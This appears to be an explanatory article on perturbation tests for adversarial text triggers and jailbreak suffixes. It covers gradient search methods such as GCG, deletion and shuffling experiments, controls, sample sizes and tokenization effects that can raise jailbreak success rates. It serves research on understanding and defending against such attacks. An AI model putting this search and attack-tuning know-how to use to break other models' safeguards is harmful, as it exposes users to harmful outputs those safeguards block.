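# Perturbation tests for adversarial text triggers: deleting, shuffling and replacing tokens to find out why a trigger works

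## Adversarial text triggers and the three questions the tests ask

An adversarial text trigger is a short sequence of words or word fragments that makes a language model produce a wrong or harmful output when added to an input. Many triggers look like nonsense and contain things like half a word, a bracket, a name or a scrap of code. Researchers mostly find them by automatic search, which doesn't explain why they work. To investigate, researchers delete tokens, reorder them, move the whole trigger or replace single tokens, and measure how much of the effect remains after each edit. They hope to learn whether the effect depends on particular words, on their arrangement or on their meaning.

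### Tokens, triggers and universal triggers

A token is the unit in which a language model processes text. A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary (32,000 entries for Meta's Llama 2 models), and the model then turns each piece into a list of numbers, its embedding. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. Punctuation marks and digits are tokens too. Some older systems used whole words or single characters instead. An edit that looks small on the page can change how the tokenizer cuts the text. One much-studied trigger consists of four strings separated by spaces, but the model processes it as six tokens, so shuffling its words and shuffling its tokens are different experiments.

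Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, introduced the kind of trigger that most of this literature starts from. They put three words in front of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word made one of these models label as contradictions 99.43% of the sentences that did follow. They found a six-token trigger for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator, after which 63 of 100 sampled texts contained explicitly racist statements.

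What makes these triggers universal is that the same string works on many inputs. An attack on one input has an easier job. The attacker has a model *f*, an input *x* and a target output *y*, and needs a trigger *a* such that the model returns *y* for that one combination. The tokens may exploit some accident of the input, and they may be useless on the next one. For a universal trigger, the attacker looks for tokens that make the target output likely on average, over all the inputs that the model might meet. In simplified notation, the objective of Wallace and colleagues is

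$$\min_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L(y,\,f(a;x))\big]$$

Here *D* is the distribution of inputs, the semicolon joins the trigger and input into one text, 𝔼 is the expected value, and *L* is the loss, which gets smaller as the model gives the target output more probability. The objective is to find the trigger tokens that minimize the expected loss of the target output over inputs from *D*.

A trigger can work well on average and still fail on some inputs, so universality is a matter of degree. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs or samples on which the trigger produces the target behaviour. Wallace and colleagues called their triggers universal even though, against a model that answers questions about a paragraph, the triggers succeeded on roughly 32% to 48% of the questions, depending on the question type.

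Universal triggers are a security concern because anyone can copy and reuse them without access to the model's internals. They are also useful for analysis. A string that works across hundreds of unrelated inputs is unlikely to depend on the quirks of any one of them, so it probably exploits some general tendency of the model. Researchers can also measure the effect of a perturbation by editing the trigger, running it on the same inputs and comparing the success rates before and after.

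The same kind of search also finds prompts for harmless ends, and much of the evidence comes from those. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, use the word autoprompt for any machine-generated prompt, harmful or not. Shin and colleagues had coined it in 2020 for the output of their own algorithm, AutoPrompt. An autoprompt can be the entire prompt, with no user input beside it, and its target can be an innocent sentence about mushrooms. Triggers that come out of a search are autoprompts put to a bad use. (Backdoor triggers, which an attacker plants in a model through poisoned training data, are another matter.)

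### Why the length of a trigger matters

The search works by swapping tokens. The researcher fixes the number of tokens and fills every position with a dummy, such as the word "the". The program runs the model on a batch of inputs and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each trigger token's embedding, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that embedding. Because tokens can only be swapped whole, the program uses the gradient to estimate how far the loss would fall if each token in the vocabulary took over the position. It tries the most promising candidates, keeps the best and repeats the process until the loss stops falling. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, refines this method by sampling possible swaps across all positions, running the model on each and keeping the one with the lowest loss. Neither method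 rewards grammar, and in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that multi-word triggers look nonsensical because the algorithm updates each token separately.

This kind of search can exchange tokens but cannot drop them. If seven tokens are enough to produce the target and the researcher has asked for ten, the search must still fill the other three positions, so the finished string contains tokens that do nothing. A token is prunable if a researcher can delete it without changing the output, and Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that prunable tokens are largely a by-product of the fixed length. They used ten tokens in their own experiments because longer prompts only seemed to add useless tokens, while shorter ones usually failed to reach the target. *Mask-GCG* (2025) also reports redundant tokens in fixed-length attack strings. One remedy would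 be a search that can also insert and delete tokens, which Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, propose for future work.

Extra length does help the search. In the sentiment attack of Wallace and colleagues, one trigger word reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words reduced it to 13%. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model reproduce sentences from Wikipedia. When they lengthened their prompts from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate rose from 40% to 67%. But a longer string gives the search more combinations to try, so the success rate could rise even if many of the successful strings contain tokens that have no effect.

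A strange fragment in the middle of a trigger may cause most of the effect, or it may only fill a position that exists because the researcher chose a trigger of that length. Researchers can't tell which by looking at the trigger, only by running an experiment. If the fragment is only filler, a theory of what it "means" to the model is wasted effort.

### Which words, which order, which meaning

The experiments address three questions, each with its own kind of edit.

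In a deletion test, the researcher removes one or more tokens and measures how much of the effect remains, to find out which words it needs. If the output stays the same, the model did not need the missing token, at least while the others were present. Two tokens can do the same job, so that the effect survives losing either one but not both. A researcher who removed tokens one at a time would wrongly conclude that both were useless. If the effect disappears, the token contributed something, but deletion alone does not show what, because removing a token also brings its neighbours together and shifts the position of every token after it.

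Shuffling and placement tests check whether the effect depends on the order of the trigger's tokens or on where the trigger appears. A shuffling test keeps the same tokens and changes their sequence. If a shuffled trigger still works, the presence of the words is enough, and the model treats the trigger more or less as a bag of keywords. If it stops working, the arrangement matters, although the reason may simply be that the shuffle split up a word's tokens. A placement test leaves the trigger intact and moves it, such as from the beginning of a paragraph to the end. This isolates the effect of the trigger's position relative to the rest of the input and to the output from the effect of its internal order. A trigger may need its exact internal order and still work anywhere.

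A substitution test checks whether a token's meaning matters. The researcher replaces the token with a related word, an unrelated word or a neutral placeholder. If only related words preserve the effect, the model is plausibly using something like the token's meaning. If hundreds of unrelated tokens work equally well, the trigger needs some token in that position, but the token's meaning hardly matters. If no replacement works, not even a close synonym, the effect depends on that exact token, and its meaning does little to explain the effect.

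The tests are most informative in combination. For example, deleting a token may break a trigger even though replacing it with almost any other token does not. The deletion test alone would suggest that the word is important, while the replacement test alone would suggest that it is irrelevant. Together, they suggest that the token is a placeholder that keeps its neighbours at the right distance from each other or from the end of the prompt.

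All of these inferences are complicated by the fact that the search keeps the best string it finds, so nearly any edit is likely to make it worse. Cherepanova and Zou describe the issue in terms of the shape of the loss. The search may settle in a flat minimum, where neighbouring strings do about as well, or in a narrow one, where a minor change breaks the attack. In a narrow minimum, every token will look indispensable, but that may reflect how the search arrived at the string more than the role of any particular word. Several studies therefore apply the same edits to control prompts written in ordinary language. If the edits damage those prompts just as much, the effect is not specific to triggers.

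### The studies and the models they used

Most of the evidence comes from six studies. They differ a good deal in what they perturbed, which may explain some of their apparent disagreements.

Wallace and colleagues ran their order and placement tests on the question-answering attack. The model, BiDAF, picks its answer out of a paragraph, so each trigger contains the target answer, surrounded by tokens that the search chose. There was one trigger each for "why", "who", "when" and "where" questions. The researchers shuffled the surrounding tokens ten times per trigger, moved the triggers from the front of the paragraph to the end, and removed tokens one by one. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned the exact target phrase. The number of questions behind each percentage ranges from 155 for "why" to 1,109 for "who".

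Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, took the GPT-2 trigger from that work and edited it by hand. They cut words from the left, tried all 24 orders of its four words and replaced the last word with others, then judged the resulting texts by reading them. They warn that findings from a single trigger may not generalize. They do not name the model they tested the edited triggers on, but elsewhere in the paper they work with GPT-2 and OPT-350M, a small text generator from Meta.

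The remaining studies work with autoprompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues, 2023) used AutoPrompt to find ten-token prompts that help RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, judge whether one sentence follows from another. These prompts perform a useful task rather than attacking the model, so the damage from an edit is measured as lost accuracy. The controls were hand-written prompts, but the study also trained the model itself on the task for those, so the results are not fully comparable. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) applied shuffling and single-token deletion to five-token prompts of the same type, used for retrieving facts.

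Melamed and colleagues looked for "evil twins", garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as a given ordinary prompt. For each of 100 ordinary instructions, they had the model write 100 responses, then searched for the string that made those responses most probable. They compared prompts by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The ordinary prompt in each pair can serve as a control for the garbled one.

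Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token prompts that make a chat model reproduce a chosen text word for word. They had 800 target texts, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful strings. They perturbed only the prompts that had succeeded, about 200 to 450 per model judging by their reported success rates. Rakotonirina and colleagues had a model continue passages from Wikipedia, searched for 10-token autoprompts that led to exactly the same continuation, and discarded the failures. This left 208 autoprompts for their main model, Pythia-6.9B, and they repeated the main experiments on five other models. For finer comparisons they used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely one text matches another.

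| Study | Models perturbed | Kind of trigger | Number | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues (2019) | BiDAF; also an ELMo-based model for token removal | Universal triggers added to a paragraph | 4 | Share of questions answered with the exact target phrase |
| Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) | RoBERTa-large (355M parameters) | Ten-token autoprompts for a harmless task | 4, results averaged | Accuracy, and the proportion of it lost |
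| Subhash and colleagues (2023) | Not named for this test | One universal GPT-2 trigger, perturbed by hand | 1 | Harmfulness of the output, judged by reading |
| Melamed and colleagues (2023) | Pythia (70M to 6.9B), Vicuna-7B, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 | Autoprompts that imitate an ordinary prompt | 100 prompt pairs per test | KL divergence |
| Cherepanova and Zou (2024) | Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, 7B and 13B | 20-token autoprompts, each for one target text | About 200 to 450 per model | Exact reproduction of the target text |
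| Rakotonirina and colleagues (2024) | Pythia-6.9B; repeated on Pythia-1.4B and 12B, OLMo-1B, 7B and 7B-Instruct | Ten-token autoprompts, each for one continuation | 208; 104 to 2,473 in the repeats | Identical continuation; BLEU |

Only Wallace and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues perturbed universal triggers. Together they tested five from the 2019 paper, the four for question answering and the one for GPT-2. The larger samples consist of autoprompts, each made for one target and most of them harmless. None of the six studies perturbed a jailbreak suffix, which an attacker appends to a harmful request so that a chat model will comply. Applying their results to jailbreaks assumes that strings found by similar searches behave alike. Rakotonirina and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold whatever search method produces the autoprompt, but they say this still needs checking.

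Most of the models are also small or old, and many are both. BiDAF dates from 2017, GPT-2 and RoBERTa from 2019, and no model in the table has more than 13 billion parameters. One reason is that the search needs a model's gradients, which companies do not release for their commercial systems. Another is the compute required. Rakotonirina and colleagues spent about 600 GPU hours on the search and another 1,500 on the perturbations for Pythia-1.4B, a tiny model by current standards. Melamed and colleagues did run their garbled prompts on commercial models, and a GPT-4 judge gave the top rating to 75 of 100 responses from Google's Gemini Pro. They did not edit those prompts, so the result shows that the strings carry over to larger models, but not whether the same edits would weaken them there.

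More recent work on designing attacks addresses some of the same questions. *Mask-GCG* learns which tokens of a jailbreak suffix matter and removes some of the rest. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) runs the GCG search with the trigger at the front of the prompt as well as at the end, and also tests finished triggers in both places. This design can separate where a trigger works best from where the search built it, which a simple placement test cannot do.

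## Setting up a test: outcome measures, controls and sample sizes

The same edit to the same trigger can appear to have little effect or to stop the trigger working, depending on how researchers define success, what they compare the results with and how many outputs they collect. These choices probably explain some of the disagreement between published tests.

### Choosing the outcome

Measuring the attack success rate requires a rule for which outputs count as successes, and the choice of rule can change the rate substantially. Wallace and colleagues hand-labeled 100 texts generated with their GPT-2 trigger and found that 63 contained explicitly racist statements. The count rises to 98 if it includes texts that were merely offensive or about race.

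A strict rule for what counts as success makes a trigger look fragile. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced one token in an autoprompt, the model's continuation changed from "making it the largest city in Arizona" to the same words ending in "Canada". This edit destroyed the effect if success means producing the identical sentence, but changed nothing if any claim about a large city counts. A loose rule makes a trigger look robust, because a trigger that starts with a 98% success rate can lose much of its strength before the rate moves. It also counts more outputs that the model would have produced without any trigger.

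Graded measures avoid the yes-or-no decision. BLEU compares two texts by the short word sequences they share. For each length *n* from one to four, it takes the share *pₙ* of the new text's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the original. Rakotonirina and colleagues use a version that does not penalize short texts, which leaves the geometric mean of the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU}=(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

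In the Arizona example, six of seven single words match, five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four quadruples, so the score is about 0.81. If the edit had instead changed "largest" to "smallest", no quadruple would match, because all four include that middle word, and the unsmoothed score would be zero. BLEU depends on where a change falls as well as on how much changes, especially in short texts. Rakotonirina and colleagues, whose continuations average only 8.4 tokens, add a small constant to prevent exact zeros. They treat a score of 0.2 or more as a moderate effect and note that even a score near 0.2 usually means a fairly similar continuation.

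KL divergence compares everything the model might write rather than one output. Let *p* be the unedited trigger, *p̃* the edited one, and *P(d|p)* the probability that the model produces the text *d* after *p*. In the definition that Melamed and colleagues use, the divergence is

$$d_{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot|p)}\big[\log P(d|p)-\log P(d|\tilde p)\big]$$

Nobody can average over every possible text, so they estimate it from *n* sampled ones:

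$$\hat d_{KL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i|p)-\log P(d_i|\tilde p)\big]$$

To estimate the divergence, the researcher generates *n* texts with the unedited trigger, runs the model over each text again with the edited trigger in front, and averages the difference in log probability. This needs no judge, but it needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. With few samples, the estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence is never negative.

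KL divergence is sensitive to changes in wording that a reader would barely notice. Melamed and colleagues tested an instruction asking for an opinion on the problems that AI could cause. Their garbled twin had a divergence of 4.3 from the original, while a clear English paraphrase by GPT-4 had one of 14.0. With natural logarithms, this means that responses to the original instruction were, on geometric average, about 74 times less probable after the garbled twin than after the original, and over a million times less probable after the paraphrase. The divergence also adds up over tokens, so longer responses produce larger values, and comparisons make sense only between responses of similar length.

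A small divergence does put a limit on how far the success rate can have moved. Melamed and colleagues cite Pinsker's inequality, which implies that, for texts sampled from the model's full distribution, the probability of any kind of output differs between the two prompts by at most

$$\sqrt{d_{KL}/2}$$

A divergence of 0.02 therefore caps the change in success rate at ten percentage points. Once the divergence reaches 2, the cap is 100 points and the inequality no longer limits the change. A large divergence shows that the output changed, but not that the harmful behaviour went away, so a researcher interested in harm still has to measure it directly.

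### Choosing the controls

The first control is to rerun the unedited trigger on the same inputs and with the same software as the edited versions. This is useful even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing models against jailbreaks, reports that greedy outputs can change when a program processes prompts of different lengths together in one batch. With a common implementation, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced its reference text of 256 tokens only 19% of the time, and a corrected implementation raised this to 71%. An experiment that required identical long outputs could have recorded an 81% failure rate without editing anything. Rakotonirina and colleagues stopped their continuations after at most 25 tokens, which leaves less room for such changes.

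The trigger's success rate before editing should also be measured on new inputs. A search picks the trigger that does best on its own examples, so its success there is partly luck, and some of it will disappear on new examples even without an edit. Wallace and colleagues searched for their question-answering triggers on 2,000 held-out training questions and measured success on a separate set. The autoprompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues start from a 100% success rate because the researchers discarded every failure. An edit can't raise that rate, so the results measure the damage to successful prompts but not the chance that an edit would fix a failed one.

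A control without the trigger shows how often the behaviour occurs anyway. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues ran the trigger's last word alone, a word that names a racial group. It led to explicit racism in 2 of 100 texts, against 63 for the full trigger. For question answering, they put only the target answer in front of the paragraph, without its surrounding words. Their results for "when" questions show why this matters:

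| Text added to the paragraph | Questions answered with the target phrase |
|---|---|
| Full trigger | 39.4% |
| Target answer alone | 28.6% |
| Target answer among random words that often surround such answers (best of 20 versions) | 29.1% |
| Trigger with its surrounding words shuffled, average of ten orders | 21.2% |
| Trigger with its surrounding words shuffled, best of ten orders | 38.0% |

Without the second row, a reader would conclude that the average shuffled trigger keeps a little over half of its effect, because 21.2 is 54% of 39.4. But the target answer does better than that on its own. A fairer measure of what an edit leaves behind subtracts the control first:

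$$\text{share of effect left}=\frac{s_{\text{edited}}-s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{full}}-s_{\text{control}}}$$

The surrounding words raise the success rate by 10.8 points in the order the search found, but on average they lower it when shuffled.

A control with the same number of random tokens tests whether any nonsense would have a similar effect. Adding ten tokens shifts the positions of everything after them and makes the input stranger, whatever the tokens are. If ten random tokens lower a classifier's accuracy by 15 points and the trigger lowers it by 20, most of the effect has little to do with the trigger's wording. The random words in the table's third row come close to this control, though Wallace and colleagues drew them from words that often appear near such answers. Subhash and colleagues randomized only the last word of the GPT-2 trigger, replacing it with 100 random English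 words in turn, and 5 of the resulting prompts led to problematic output. That rate is a useful baseline for judging any deliberate replacement of the word.

Natural control prompts should go through the same edits, as they did in the studies by Melamed and colleagues and Rakotonirina and colleagues. Making the two kinds of prompt comparable is difficult. The natural prompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues average 39 tokens and their autoprompts have ten, so deleting one token removes under 3% of a natural prompt but 10% of an autoprompt. They partly address this by reporting results for the last ten tokens of the natural prompts separately. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens in the first six positions of both kinds of prompt.

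### How many samples are enough

Suppose a trigger produces the target behaviour in 6 of 10 samples, and in 3 of 10 after an edit. Ten samples are too few to show that the edit halved the effect, because they give only a very rough estimate of the underlying rate. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind that Melamed and colleagues report, gives the range of rates reasonably consistent with the observed count. Its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time.

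| Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 70% |

The intervals for 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 overlap from 26% to 65%, about two-thirds of the width of either. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two rates are the same, but Fisher's exact test doesn't show a difference here either. If two variants were equally effective and had nine successes between them, the split would be at least this uneven 37% of the time. Even ten failures in a row don't show that an edit stopped the trigger from working, because the true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

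To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 30%, a researcher needs about 42 samples per variant, and detecting a drop from 60% to 50% requires nearly 390. Subhash and colleagues generated 10 texts for each shortened version of their trigger, which is enough to detect a very large drop but not to rank the versions. The question-answering tests are larger, but their sample sizes vary by question type. With 713 "when" questions, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 155 "why" questions, a rate near 30% has a margin of about 7. If two versions of the "why" trigger were each tested on their own set of questions, their rates would have to differ by roughly ten points for the difference to exceed the margin of error.

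Testing both versions of the trigger on the same inputs can make a difference easier to detect, because the inputs where the two agree drop out of the comparison. Suppose the original trigger succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs and the edited one on 50. If the edited trigger fails on ten inputs where the original worked, and the two agree everywhere else, the difference is very unlikely to be chance (about 1 in 500). If they disagree on 50 inputs, with only the original succeeding on 30 and only the edited version on 20, a gap of that size would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case they are looking at if a paper reports only the rates.

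Triggers differ from one another, so a test needs samples from many of them. A thousand texts from the GPT-2 trigger would give a precise estimate of how that trigger responds to an edit, but would not show whether other triggers respond the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled each of 208 autoprompts ten times, which gives 2,080 outputs. Outputs from the same autoprompt tend to resemble each other, so treating all of them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow. It is safer to average within each trigger first and then calculate the interval across triggers.

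### Reporting the best of many

In the shuffling results above, reordered versions of the "when" trigger succeed on 21.2% of questions on average, and the best of ten orders succeeds on 38.0%, nearly as many as the original. Someone who reported only the best would conclude that order hardly matters. The average describes how well a random reordering works, while the best shows that at least one other order works. Wallace and colleagues publish both figures and conclude that the models are sensitive to order but that several orders are effective.

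With 713 questions per order, luck can account for only two or three points of the best score, but with small samples it can account for all of it. Suppose ten shuffled variants each have a true success rate of 30% and are tested with ten samples each. The chance that at least one scores 5 of 10 or better is 80%, and for 6 of 10 or better it is 38%. With 24 variants, the number of possible orders of four words, the chance that at least one scores 6 or better rises to 69%. A researcher who wants to claim that a particular variant works should therefore run it again on new samples and report the second result.

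The definition of success can introduce the same bias. Some jailbreak evaluations count an attack as successful if any of *n* attempts succeeds. *AdversariaLLM* plots a cumulative rate of this kind, using the trigger from every step of the search, and labels it as such. This measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it is a poor choice for a perturbation test. An edit that cuts the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts only from 99% to 92%.

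### Errors in judging

Deciding whether a text is harmful takes judgement, whereas checking for an exact match does not. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are highly subjective. They describe four separate categories, but their percentages for the small GPT-2 model add up to 110%, so either some texts received two labels or one of the figures is wrong. Subhash and colleagues also judged texts by reading them, but they report no measure of agreement between readers.

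Rakotonirina and colleagues did measure agreement, though on a different task. All four of them marked which tokens in an autoprompt seemed important for the continuation. On a test set of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63.3% of the time and at least three agreed 89.8% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if four people chose yes-or-no labels by tossing coins, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time.

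Most recent jailbreak research uses another language model as the judge. *AdversariaLLM* says that models trained specifically as judges often align poorly with human judgement or come with faulty or slow software, and that results from general-purpose models are hard to compare because researchers word their instructions differently. Its companion package offers 13 judges, which suggests there is little agreement on a standard.

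Simple arithmetic shows what judging errors do to a perturbation test. If the true success rate is *s*, and the judge misses a share *m* of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured rate is

$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f$$

If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, a true success rate of 60% appears as 58%, while a trigger that an edit has completely disabled still appears to work 10% of the time. Every difference between variants shrinks by a fifth. Researchers can correct for this if they have checked the judge against human labels. The problem is worse if the error rates depend on the edit. For example, an edited trigger may produce garbled text that still contains alarming words, and a judge that reacts to those words will label it a success. Human readers' errors could also depend on the edit if they knew which version of the trigger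 produced the text, so they should not be told.

### When an edit changes the tokens as well as the text

If a trigger contains the tokens "note", "X" and "book", deleting "X" leaves "notebook", which the tokenizer may well encode as one token. In that case, an edit meant to remove one token has removed three and added a new one. Researchers can deal with this problem, called retokenization, in two ways. They can edit the list of tokens and feed it straight to the model, which keeps the edit exact but gives the model "note" and "book" as separate tokens, a sequence that typed text would not produce. Or they can turn the edited trigger back into text and tokenize it again, which makes the edit less precise but matches what an attacker could send.

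Wallace and colleagues retokenized after every replacement in their GPT-2 search and found that changes in segmentation rarely affected the search, because triggers of three to six tokens offer few opportunities for such changes. They were describing the search, not the later perturbation tests, and shuffling disturbs far more token boundaries than replacing one token does. Subhash and colleagues retokenized all 24 orders of their four words and noticed that a word's position changed how the tokenizer split it. Their test therefore mixes the effect of word order with that of different tokens.

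A trigger's tokens can also merge with the text next to it, such as the user's request or the fixed formatting around each chat message. *AdversariaLLM* points out that earlier jailbreak tools miss these merges because they convert the trigger to text and back on its own to see whether the same tokens return. *AdversariaLLM* instead checked 750,000 candidate triggers from 3,000 GCG runs as part of the full conversation, and found 2% more token sequences that cannot be entered as text than existing checks did. These sequences appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some cases they made up as much as 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks. Together with other tokenization fixes, the new check raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models. Merges are a particular problem for placement tests, since moving a trigger changes the text on both sides of it.

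The harm from an unusual tokenization depends on the model. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split ordinary English text in ways the tokenizer never would and gave it to several models. Across 20 benchmarks with randomly chosen splits, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. These three models had been trained to follow instructions. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, did much worse, and their output was largely misspelled nonsense after a prompt split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model treat the odd splits as spelling mistakes, and that base models then imitate them.

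This matters because much of the perturbation evidence comes from GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are base models. If an edit leaves them with an unusual token sequence, that alone may make the output incoherent, and under a strict outcome measure the missing token will then look essential. The risk is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, since Zheng and colleagues resplit whole prompts and found less damage when the splits stayed close to the normal ones.

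The reassuring results for instruction-trained models also come from English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the exercise in 27 languages. On average, random splits reduced performance by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The drop was larger in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many small pieces. Even in English, the models were more likely to get questions with more fragmented text wrong after resplitting. Search-made triggers are full of word fragments and often mix scripts, so they resemble the vulnerable cases more than ordinary English.

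A researcher can test the effect of tokenization directly by keeping the trigger's text unchanged, splitting it into different tokens and measuring the success rate again. If the rate falls, tokenization may also explain part of the drop seen after other edits.

### When the edited input is merely strange

The last confound is harder to remove. An edited string may fail because it is unlike anything the model was trained on, rather than because the deleted token carried necessary information. Researchers who study feature importance have argued about this for years, because they also use deletion tests. They explain a model's decision by removing words from the input and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit Hooker and colleagues with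 the most concrete version of the objection, which is that when performance drops after a removal, it is unclear whether the lost information or the unfamiliar kind of input caused the drop.

Hase and colleagues think this is not quite right. They argue that for one trained model the cause is clear, because the words changed and the prediction changed with them. Making the edited input familiar would have required different training data, which would have produced a different model. They object instead to how people interpret the result. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike anything in training, the model's response depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights. In their example, a classifier trained on single words is tested by replacing the word with a blank marker that never appeared in training, so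 every importance score depends on the model's untrained response to the marker.

They also measured how much the method of removal matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five ways of doing so. Replacing tokens with the models' own mask token, or blocking the models' attention to them, reduced accuracy the least. Cutting the tokens out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Each method removed the same tokens, so the lost information cannot explain these gaps. A deletion test and a placeholder test may likewise give different results for a trigger because they remove tokens differently.

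Their remedy was to train the models on inputs with random tokens missing. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it raised accuracy on edited inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between removal methods. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also changes the training. It notes that masked language models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while importance tests can mask up to 100%. It proposes fine-tuning with heavier masking, then using a statistical test to check whether an edited input still resembles the model's training data. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to write natural-looking alternatives to the input. Results were consistent across different generators but not across other ways of replacing tokens.

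Neither remedy is easy to apply to triggers. Retraining produces a different model, on which the old trigger may not work at all, and a generator that writes natural-looking text would remove the nonsense that the researcher wants to study. But a trigger is already strange, so deleting a token may not make it much stranger. The problem may be worse for the natural control prompts, which go from familiar to unfamiliar when edited. If a natural prompt is as fragile as a trigger, the two may be failing for different reasons.

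A researcher can compare edits that are about equally strange. Strangeness remains a plausible explanation if deleting any token ruins the effect, but if deleting one token ruins it and deleting its neighbours does nothing, the token itself is the better explanation. If the trigger fails after an edit, fluent, harmless output suggests that the model no longer responds to the trigger, while gibberish suggests that the edit broke something more general.

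### A checklist

- Fix the success rule before running the test, and score the same outputs under one strict and one loose rule.
- Rerun the unedited trigger alongside the edited ones, on inputs that played no part in the search.
- Include a run without the trigger, random tokens of the same length, and natural prompts of similar length under the same edits.
- Plan for at least 40 samples per variant to detect a halving from 60%, and for several hundred to detect a ten-point drop.
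- Use the same inputs for every variant, and report how often the outcomes differ in each direction.
- Test more than one trigger, and calculate intervals across triggers.
- Give the average over all variants next to the best one, and retest the best on new samples.
- Hide the variant from whoever judges the outputs, and check a model judge against human labels.
- Save the exact token sequence that reached the model, including the text around the trigger.
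- Remove tokens in at least two ways, such as deletion and a placeholder, and treat a result that appears with only one of them as provisional.

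## Deleting tokens: which parts of a trigger are needed

Researchers can run a deletion test by removing tokens one at a time, by cutting the trigger down from one end, or by deleting tokens as long as the trigger still works. A token can look essential under one procedure and useless under another.

### How to run the test

Leave-one-out is the simplest procedure. The researcher removes one token, runs the shortened trigger on the test inputs, records the success rate, puts the token back and moves on to the next. If *s(a)* is the success rate of the full trigger *a*, and *a₋ᵢ* is the trigger without its *i*-th token, that token's score is

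$$g(a_i)=s(a)-s(a_{-i})$$

A score near zero means the trigger works about as well without the token, and a negative score means it works better. A ten-token trigger requires ten shortened versions.

In truncation, the researcher removes tokens one by one from one end, without putting them back, and measures the success rate after each cut. This is quick and shows how long a piece of the trigger has to be to work. But if the effect disappears at the fourth cut, the fourth token may have been important from the start, or it may have become important only because the first three were gone. Truncation from the left also can't identify a useless token near the right end, because that token stays in the trigger until the last few cuts.

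Greedy pruning looks for a shorter trigger that still does the whole job. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied it to their autoprompts as follows:

1. Remove each token in turn and run the model on every shortened version.
2. Keep a version that still produces the original output, choosing at random if there are several.
3. Repeat from that shorter version.
4. Stop when every further deletion changes the output, or when only one token is left.

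For ten tokens, this takes at most 54 runs (10 + 9 + … + 2). If more than one token remains, each is necessary as long as the others stay, but a shorter version may exist. Suppose a trigger contains a pair of brackets. Deleting one bracket might change the output because the other is now unmatched, while deleting both might change nothing. Greedy pruning deletes only one token at a time, so it keeps both brackets. Because step 2 involves random choices, repeating the pruning can also leave different tokens.

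A universal trigger has no single output to preserve, so the researcher needs a threshold instead, such as a success rate within two percentage points of the original. The researcher should compare each shortened version with the full trigger. If they compare it only with the previous version, small losses can add up without any one of them crossing the threshold.

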